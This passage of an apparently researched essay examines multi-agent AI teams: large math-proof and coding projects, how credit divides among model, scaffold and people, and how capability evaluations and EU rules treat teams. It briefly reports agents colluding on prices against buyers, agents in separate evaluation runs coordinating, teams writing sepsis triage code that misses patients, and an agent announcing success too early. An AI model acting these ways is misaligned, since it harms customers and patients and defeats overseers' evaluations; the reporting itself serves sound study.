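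Larger groups do not necessarily correct such failures. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of 20 to 500. This tendency stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, so a bad consensus may be at least as hard to escape in a large group as in a small one.

Whether an emergent pattern counts as a failure can depend on whose goal is used to judge it. When Anthropic had agents set prices as competing sellers, those with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers without any direct channel still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. This was bad for buyers, but together the sellers succeeded at something none of them could have done alone.

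Emergence therefore does not show ability. In the sense used here, a group has an ability only if it would usually succeed when it tried. To show that the ability also depends on how the group is organised, researchers must change the organisation and check whether the group succeeds less often. Fact forwarding on HiddenBench meets both requirements, since the team was right 96% of the time and teams that communicated in other ways did much worse. The debate among Llama agents meets neither, because it rarely succeeded and replacing the messages did not make it do worse.

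An ability can depend on how the group is organised and still be based in each member's weights. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B agents on messages from their own group's discussions, mainly opening messages that covered all of the sender's private facts. After one round of training, the agents were no more accurate alone than before, but their group gained 17.7 percentage points on tasks that both the old and the new agents could solve alone. The improvement was in every agent's weights, but testing one agent alone would not have revealed it.

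## What large teams of agents have achieved and who deserves the credit

Researchers can run a hidden-profile task hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. The projects that made teams of agents famous cost far more, and most ran only once. Their records still show a good deal about what the model, the other agents and the people in charge each contributed.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

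For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations allow this, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI began the project on September 1, 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Staff assigned groups of agents to all the open problems in the set and to some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, staff gave separate groups different versions of the problem. Versions A and B call for a proof that flows stay smooth, and versions C and D call for a proof that they can break down.

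Staff then redirected the work as results came in. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, proved that a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), even with no outside force. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising prize problem, moved agents to it from the other problems and added the Euler result to their prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model once it was available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the other groups. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

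The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of the work, each wrote an average of about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages. The agents therefore seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work, although a few messages could still have been decisive. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

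The proof also relied heavily on a method that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They construct an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, or layers, and combine them into one flow with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but combining the layers made the outside force too irregular for the prize conditions. The remaining step was to find a combination that kept the force smooth.

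Others dispute how much of the approach was OpenAI's own. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problems, and Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, while Bubeck said that its Euler proof used a completely different one. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, Buckmaster and Alpöge would deserve part of the credit that seems to belong to the models' weights.

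OpenAI does not report testing a single agent, or agents that did not communicate, on a similar budget. A fair test would give 10,000 agents the Euler result and 13 million tokens each, and not let them communicate. The project's groups varied in size, but they can't serve as even a rough experiment because they worked on different versions of the problem and OpenAI does not report how the smaller groups did.

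### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles had already discovered a proof, and the task for Anthropic's agents was to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This is a huge task because published proofs skip obvious steps and build on centuries of mathematics, most of which nobody has translated into Lean.

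The early attempts also used teams of agents, but they failed. The agents had some success at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Their work supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code. After these attempts, Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

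Prove2Me keeps the plan outside any agent's context. If an agent can't prove a statement directly, it splits the statement into smaller ones, which a shared graph links to the original. Other agents can search the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so agents can work in parallel without editing the same text, and plain-language descriptions help them find results they can reuse. With this platform, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

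Communication also helped agents avoid trying to prove false statements. Lean rejects a faulty proof, but it doesn't flag the statement itself as false. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, an agent was relying on a claim about the denominators in certain series when another agent pointed out that the claim was wrong. The first agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned approach.

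People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem, though they occasionally set priorities, such as finishing a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two existing formalisation projects.

That the attempts succeeded after earlier failures is good evidence that the shared platform, Prove2Me, mattered. But Prove2Me brought several changes at once, including faster checking, and both the failed and the successful attempts used teams. DAPLab, the Columbia group behind the platform, claims that such a proof is too large and interconnected for any single agent, but it reports no test of one agent working alone with Prove2Me and 6 billion tokens.

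Martin and colleagues described a second run with 1,000 agents in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). The run was much faster, but team size was not the only change.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
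| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Shared memory | Prove2Me | General-purpose database and code repository |
| Starting material | One-line goal and existing human projects | 60 statements to prove, definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run |
| Steering by people | Occasional | None, but 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh of that |

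The scaffold told the lead to divide the work but not how. iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian press report, describes what the lead did. Within ten minutes, it had set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It first assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each of the 60 statements. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three, and the lead postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available. It moved nearly all the helpers to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. Helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and picked them up without waiting for the lead.

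The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument depends on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at under 1%. Once most other statements were done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

A baseline for this run would be fairly easy to set up. Anthropic could keep the opening arrangement of 16 or 17 agents per statement, forbid communication between them and have a program collect the proofs that Lean accepts. These agents might well prove the 13 statements that the team finished in its first two hours. They would probably struggle with Langlands–Tunnell, where an agent could save a lot of work by building on lemmas that others had proved.

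The cost would not be prohibitive either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so 2 billion output tokens would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of input. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a single agent working one step at a time might need more than three years to do the work of 1,000 agents.

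### Sixteen agents and a compiler

The 16 agents that wrote a C compiler had no lead agent. Over two weeks, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 70,000 per session. Carlini assigned some of them special jobs. One merged duplicate code, another worked on the compiler's speed and a third criticised the design from an expert programmer's point of view.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites and could compile the game Doom. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisations turned off. It also had to use GCC to compile a small piece of code that Linux needs to start on ordinary PC processors, because the version it produced itself was too large.

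The obvious single-agent baseline for this project is one agent running the same sessions one after another, with the same tests and the same $20,000. Because the agents kept their memory of the project in the repository, the serial simulation argument implies that one agent could do much the same work. It would take up to 32 weeks instead of two, but it would never have to merge conflicting changes from other agents. Carlini reports no such run, so the project doesn't show whether using 16 agents did anything beyond saving time.

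Even less is known about the team of more than 1,000 agents that built an operating system in eight days. According to Hindustan Times, one engineer gave Fable 5.2 the task and an empty folder. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. Agents could probably do much of the work on these components in parallel. But the article gives no token count and mentions no attempt by a single agent, so it is impossible to tell how much the team helped.

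Comparisons on smaller tasks have had mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that communicating agents beat independent ones when they had enough computing power and clear feedback. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Tao Lin (2026) gave single agents and teams the same tasks and tools but did not equalise their budgets. At most one of six multi-agent systems beat a comparable single agent on average accuracy, and the other five scored lower at a higher cost. The Fermat and compiler projects had plenty of computing power and very clear feedback, so communication plausibly helped them, but how much is unknown.

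### What smaller groups have done

The number of agents is a poor guide to a result's importance. OpenAI's Euler proof settled a major question in its own right with nearly 100 agents in about 50 hours. That is roughly 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the 880,000 that the Navier–Stokes proof may have taken. The Euler result also helped the Navier–Stokes project, because it was included in that project's prompts.

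Buckmaster and Alpöge proved their own Euler result, that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and had a version checked in Lean by August 22, before OpenAI's effort began. They worked with models from several companies, including OpenAI, and Buckmaster describes progress over most of the past year as slow. The result is evidence that a breakthrough on closely related equations did not require a huge team. It is weaker evidence about what agents can do alone, because two experts chose the direction and judged the output.

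Anthropic also tried Prove2Me with ordinary consumer subscriptions. In three days, agents on three personal plans produced a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. These agents were still a team, and the theorem is much easier to formalise than Fermat's. But a shared record of what remains to be proved seems useful even with only a few agents.

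These cases show that a result can seem to have required a vast team simply because its developers used one, though none of them shows that a small group could have solved Navier–Stokes.

### Cursor's two swarms

The best evidence about structure comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools and has twice reorganised a large project. Its first project, a web browser written from scratch, began with one agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to build the browser and repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of its work, announced success far too early and got stuck on complicated details. Running several agents on separate parts increased the output but hardly improved the results, because the agents couldn't communicate.

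Lin then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. The new set-up could build a simple browser, but Lin judged that a single agent would take far too long to build a complete one. This judgment was about speed and doesn't settle whether a single agent could eventually build a complete browser.

In the first team, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file to edit it, and agents often failed to release the lock, so 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that even without the lock, agents with no hierarchy avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

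Carlini's team of 16 equal agents did much better, so a team without a lead isn't bound to fail. The agents claimed each task with a separate small file, and their version control software settled any clashes. They also used a different model, and their detailed tests made it obvious which problem to work on next.

Cursor eventually settled on planners and workers. A planner splits a goal into tasks and can hand part of the goal to another planner, but writes no code. A worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that assigned it, without talking to other workers. Hundreds of workers organised this way ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor changed both the model and the structure between the lone Opus 4.5 agent and this run, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the striking difference in results.

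A later experiment separated them better. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compared the browser project's system with a redesigned one at rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. Both swarms used the same models, had the same time limit, and worked from the 835-page manual without source code, tests or internet access. Lin graded the results with a large set of database queries that the agents did not know about.

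Lin repeated the comparison with four choices of model. GPT-5.5 filled every role in one pair of runs, and Grok 4.5 filled every role in another. In the other two pairs, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. The new swarm scored higher with every choice. After four hours, its runs had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, while the old swarm's runs had passed between 11% and 77%. All the new swarm's runs later reached 100%.

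The runs with Grok 4.5 show what went wrong in the old swarm.

| Grok 4.5 in every role | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Paused within 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Conflicting changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm wrote three packages for the same database language because planners with no information about one another had each built one. Test scores don't fully capture such waste. When Fable 5 did the planning, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old swarm's program had 64,305 lines and the new swarm's had 9,908.

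Since the models stayed the same within each pair, the improvement must come from the scaffold and the organisation it imposed. But Lin changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. The new swarm had its own version control system, shared design documents, a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, several kinds of reviewer and a guide that the agents wrote for their successors. Lin also matched the runs by time but not by tokens, and one run of each kind is a small sample.

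The experiment shows that a badly organised team can waste much of its members' ability, but not that a swarm beats one agent. Cursor reports the cost of some "solo" runs, but the term seems to mean that one model filled every role, and Lin graded those runs only informally.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers can measure what one part of a system contributes by replacing or removing it and keeping everything else the same. The resulting shares need not add up to 100%. If a project needs both a capable model and a reliable checker, removing either one makes the project fail, so by this measure each deserves all the credit. Such comparisons can show only how much one part matters when the others are in place.

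A better model has often made the difference between failure and success. Carlini had tested earlier Claude models on the compiler. Opus 4.5 could write one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, whereas the Opus 4.6 team's compiler could compile Linux. Carlini doesn't say whether the earlier models also worked in teams, so some of the gain may come from the team. But the team was still limited by its model. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults, but new features kept breaking old ones.

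**Lead agent.** Cursor's costs suggest that planning needs a strong model more than carrying out the plan does. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. A run cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in every role and $1,339, for similar quality, with Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5 workers. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large task, such as the first division of the work, need a frontier model. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the cheaper workers were not weak models. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts Composer 2.5 at about the level of GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. Lin also did not test a cheap planner with expensive workers, and Kim and colleagues found that strong helpers mattered more than a strong lead in web searches.

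**Structure and shared memory.** Cursor's comparison is the best evidence that structure matters, and the rescue of the first Fermat project is the best evidence that shared memory does. The two are hard to separate, since Prove2Me's graph both recorded what the agents had done and determined what they could do next. In the second Fermat run, in November, the lead agent set up its own record system in an ordinary database, so a newer model supplied much of the organisation that people had designed for the first run in August. The model therefore deserves some of the credit for the second run that would have gone to the scaffold in the first.

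Because Lean checked their proofs, the Fermat agents could build on thousands of one another's results without having to trust them. Carlini put most of his effort into the compiler's tests, and warns that agents with a poor checker will solve the wrong problem. The Navier–Stokes project seems to have depended less on formal checking, at least during the search for a proof. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version, which took 17 hours, only after the other agents had found the proof.

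**Human direction.** People made their main contributions to the Navier–Stokes proof before and between the agents' attempts. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had supplied the central method, and OpenAI's staff chose the versions of the problem, recognised the value of the Euler result and passed insights between groups. The second Fermat run had no steering of this kind, but it began with 59 intermediate statements, and choosing good ones is a large part of planning a proof. No project has given similar agents only the final goal to measure how much human direction contributes.

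### One agent's success or the group's

Even perfect comparisons of this kind would leave open the philosophical question of who or what deserves credit for the success. In *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, Pritchard (2022) distinguishes three ways that other people can contribute to a scientist's knowledge.

In the simplest case, which Pritchard calls socially facilitated cognition, a scientist relies on a colleague's report, such as an instrument reading, and has good reason to trust it. The colleague helps, but the scientist's own judgment still explains a significant part of the success.

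Socially extended cognition requires a much closer relationship. For example, two scientists might have worked together for so long, and respond to each other so readily, that one's thinking becomes part of the other's thought process. The credit for a success still belongs to one person, whose thinking now includes the colleague's work.

Pritchard uses "distributed cognition" for cases where the group, rather than its individual members, deserves the credit for a success. This is stronger than the common use of the term, because it implies that the group is an agent with its own beliefs. Pritchard argues that anyone who claims distributed cognition in this sense must show that neither of the weaker descriptions is enough.

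A lead agent with helpers fits the weaker descriptions best. When a lead sends one brief and reads one report, it relies on testimony, much as the scientist relies on a colleague's reading. A lead that keeps adjusting its plan to what the helpers find comes closer to extended cognition. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and result, but currently stumble when they must deal with one another as lasting peers. If so, today's agents are best at the arrangements that least support the idea of a group agent.

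The second Fermat run moved away from this pattern as it went on. At first, the lead's decision to postpone 47 statements clearly shaped the result. But during the work on Langlands–Tunnell, the lead mainly assigned helpers, who did the mathematics and created many of the subtasks themselves. It would be odd to credit the lead with that proof merely for choosing who worked on it.

This still doesn't mean that the group, rather than one of its agents, knows the theorem. Some agent has to combine the last few results into the final proof, and it has excellent reason to rely on them because Lean has checked each one. Mathematicians likewise rely on published lemmas they haven't verified themselves. The last agent can therefore know, with a great deal of help, that the theorem is true, which is the simplest of Pritchard's three cases. But probably no agent understands the entire proof, and a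 defender of group knowledge would have to show that the group does.

A group of peers is a better candidate for distributed cognition. No agent in the compiler project had the whole plan in its context, and each session ended after a small part of the work. Some files worked separately but failed when the compiler handled them together, so success depended on whether different agents' changes worked together. It is hard to credit the whole compiler to the agent that happened to make the last fix before Linux compiled. Pritchard's account covers only processes that produce beliefs, so applying it to a computer program goes beyond its scope, but the question of credit is similar.

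The compiler could instead be the success of one person using a team of agents, since Carlini chose the goal, assigned the special roles and redesigned the tests when the agents got stuck. OpenAI's staff could claim similar credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. Both cases could be facilitated cognition with a human at the centre. They don't look like extended cognition, because people who step in occasionally are not closely integrated with thousands of agents.

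The philosopher K. Brad Wray offers another reason to credit individuals. When someone on a scientific team falsifies data, the other members blame that person and not the team, which suggests that responsibility lay with individuals all along. Pritchard thinks this is a serious challenge to distributed cognition. The same reasoning often applies to agents, because a code repository records who made each change and a broken feature can be traced to the agent that broke it.

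Cursor's old swarm is harder to describe this way. In the run with Grok 4.5, 1,173 agents touched the file that collected 7,771 conflicts. Each agent may have added only a little code, and none had the job of keeping the file small, so no single agent was to blame. That doesn't mean the swarm was itself an agent that deserved the blame. Cursor solved the problem by letting workers flag oversized files and having another agent split them up, so the people who wrote the original rules may have been responsible.

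## How capability evaluations should treat teams of agents

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe to release long before anyone settles how to assign credit for what its teams achieve. They rely partly on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including things that could be dangerous. An evaluator can test the model with a single call, one long run or a team of a thousand copies, and the scores may differ widely. Which setup is right depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

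### Comparing models, predicting use and ruling out danger

To find out which of two models is better, an evaluator should change only the model and keep the scaffold, tools and budget the same. On BrowseComp, the web search test, for example, GPT-5.5 scores 84.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.3% as single agents, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' figures. The table also lists a team score of 88.5% for Opus 4.8, but no team score for GPT-5.5. Someone who compared 88.5% with 84.4% would wrongly conclude that Opus 4.8 was the better model by four points.

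To predict how a system will perform in use, evaluators need to test that system. A hospital that plans to have a team of agents sort patient records should test the same team, with the tools, instructions and human checks it will have in daily work. A score for the model alone could be too high or too low.

To rule out a danger, such as serious help with a cyberattack, an evaluator should test the strongest team that a plausible user could assemble. If having a capability means that the model would usually succeed if it tried, then trying may include running a hundred agents for a week, since a well-funded attacker could do that. It matters little here whether the team succeeds because its agents communicate or because they use many tokens, since the attack does the same damage either way. The cause matters when a developer chooses a safeguard, because restricting communication won't help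 if separate runs with the same token budget would also succeed.

| Purpose | What to test | Baseline | Cost of crediting too much | Cost of crediting too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Each model in the same scaffold, on the same budget | The other models under the same conditions | A better scaffold passes for a better model | Progress that appears only in long runs or teams goes unnoticed |
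| Predicting use | The whole system as deployed | The system it would replace, or one agent at the same cost | People rely on a team that fails | People miss a useful tool, or a harmful behaviour surprises them |
| Ruling out danger | The strongest team a plausible user could assemble | What that user could do without the model | Needless delays and restrictions | A dangerous model reaches the public |

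When the possible harm is severe, underestimating a system's capabilities is usually worse than overestimating them, so evaluators should test it under conditions that help it perform well. But giving only one of two models these conditions would make a comparison between them unfair.

### Bringing out the most a model can do

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for trying to bring out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of many answers. It also lists multi-agent set-ups, in which several instances of a model criticise one another's answers or debate. The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

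Under this protocol, evaluators use a team to find out what one model can do, so they count the team's success towards the model's capabilities. This is sensible for ruling out danger, because the developer decides whether to release the model, and anyone with access to it can make copies work together. The Institute also uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in how well they write prompts and whether they can afford the computing that a multi-agent system needs. Evaluators should therefore specify whose abilities and budget they are imitating.

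In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how much the choice of scaffold affects a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human professional would need. METR normally uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, one agent takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy before every action, several propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

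METR compared ReAct and Triframe with two commercial programming tools that their makers had optimised for their own models. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, whereas Anthropic's Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

METR resampled the results many times to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. In both scaffolds, the limit was 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving in Claude Code at its limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

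So METR probably did not miss much of what these two models could do on its tasks by using simpler scaffolds. This is weak evidence about large teams, because Triframe's subagents only help choose one action at a time, and Claude Code's only assist a main agent. People also normally use Codex and Claude Code interactively, and METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user.

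The study also shows a problem with keeping the scaffold fixed. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so a shared scaffold would put one of them at a disadvantage. But if each model gets its best scaffold, the evaluator is comparing two combinations of model and scaffold. Evaluators could reasonably publish both the scores in a shared scaffold and the best scores they reached after putting the same effort into each model.

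### What larger budgets reveal

Token budgets can matter more than scaffolds. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than usual on five tests, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests.

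A single agent worked on each task in a simple loop. When its context grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The agent could submit new answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was right, and five without it.

McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether it is better to spend a fixed budget on one long run or divide it among ten shorter ones. The last two columns of the table show the results, averaged over the six models.

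| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit (points) | One long run succeeds (%) | At least one of ten short runs succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
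| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Still, a test at the usual budget would have underestimated some models considerably. It would also have hidden progress, because newer models made better use of large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably.

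The study did not test agents that communicate, but it shows how easily a team could get too much credit. Suppose a team of ten agents scored 60% on Humanity's Last Exam with the same total budget. It would beat one long run by 18 points but do no better than ten separate runs with a perfect way of choosing among their answers. Users often lack such a way of choosing, so a fair report would also give the separate runs' score with a realistic selection method, such as a vote.

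The best baseline also changes as models improve. Dividing the budget into short runs helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An evaluator who always compares teams against a vote over short runs may therefore have a weaker baseline each year.

Evaluators also have to make sure that agents in separate runs can't exchange messages, because a baseline of supposedly independent runs is of little use if they can. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the AI Security Institute found that agents in different evaluation runs had coordinated with one another.

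For ruling out danger, the most important question is whether a score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

This gives g, the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 40% to 43% when the token budget doubles, g is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10. They take a value below 1 to mean that the curve has nearly levelled off. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, g was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens. The models' scores are therefore minimum estimates of what each could do, even without a team.

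### Team scores in system cards

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has reported separate BrowseComp scores for a single agent and a team for several models. The last column of the table shows how many of the single agent's failures the team avoided.

| Model | One agent (%) | Team (%) | Reduction in failures |
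|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.73 | 86.57 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 44% |

The advantage of a team has grown across these three models, even though the single agents improved too. In the short tests, by contrast, strong agents had little to gain from one another. However, these are three results from one developer on one kind of task, and web search is unusually easy to divide among agents. We also can't tell from the scores whether the teams used more tokens. According to the newsletter Natural 20, the Mythos 5 card reports that teams gave the best trade-off between score and waiting time, but agents that work in parallel would save time even if they never communicated.

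Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration among the areas it tested, so teams are becoming a normal part of capability testing. But a team's score on web search is mainly useful to customers. To inform a decision about release, developers would need to publish the same pair of scores for dangerous tasks, along with the number of agents and tokens each system used.

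### When a team behaves worse than one agent

Teams can also differ from single agents in what they tend to do, not just in what they can do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams tasks in which a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both because treatment cost $4,000.

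The team had a manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers could not message each other. Every agent used the same Claude model. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each set-up about 30 times.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its gap on one task predicted how much worse its team would behave than a single agent on the other.

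Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. On average across the models, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher on safety than the team, but statistically adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points. In the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

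Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification and a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it. Together, these brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent.

Treating fewer patients saves money, so the teams made a different compromise between the two goals, and these results do not show that they were less able to detect sepsis. Still, a missed case was fatal in this scenario, and few hospitals would want that compromise. The study covers only Claude models, and teams that divide the work differently might do better. Earlier work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that the gap depends heavily on the model and was much smaller for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.1.

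Testing agents separately isn't enough to predict how they will behave as a team. The same nine agents behaved very differently once one of them had responsibility for the whole, so the test has to give agents the roles they will have in practice.

### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how they can do this. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, but the obligations themselves are law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able to demand access to models for evaluation since August 2, 2026. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide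 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of models, not of the systems that others build with them. But providers who sign it agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available while it runs. Their evaluations must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting scaffolding, tools and computing budgets. The elicitation must be at least as good as what relevant attackers could achieve, and it must match how people are likely to use the model.

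The Code covers interacting models mainly as possible sources of risk. The sources it lists include a tendency to collude with other AI models, a tendency to coordinate badly or conflict with them, access to other models as tools, and the ability to run many processes in parallel. Providers must consider these sources when they identify risks, but the Code does not explicitly require them to test a team.

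Even so, the general rules often imply a duty to test teams. If customers commonly run a model as a lead agent with fifty helpers, testing one agent does not match the expected use. Nor does it match what an attacker who could afford a hundred agents might do. A provider that claims teams add nothing on the task in question would need evidence from testing at least one good team.

It is less clear what the rules require of a company that builds a team from other companies' models. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission treats agents as covered by the AI Act's existing definitions of models and systems, but calls its thinking about them preliminary. The Commission was still assessing the new risks of agents in April 2026, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The company that builds the team would have to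 follow the Act's rules for AI systems, but the Code's detailed standards for elicitation are addressed to the models' providers, who may know nothing about the team.

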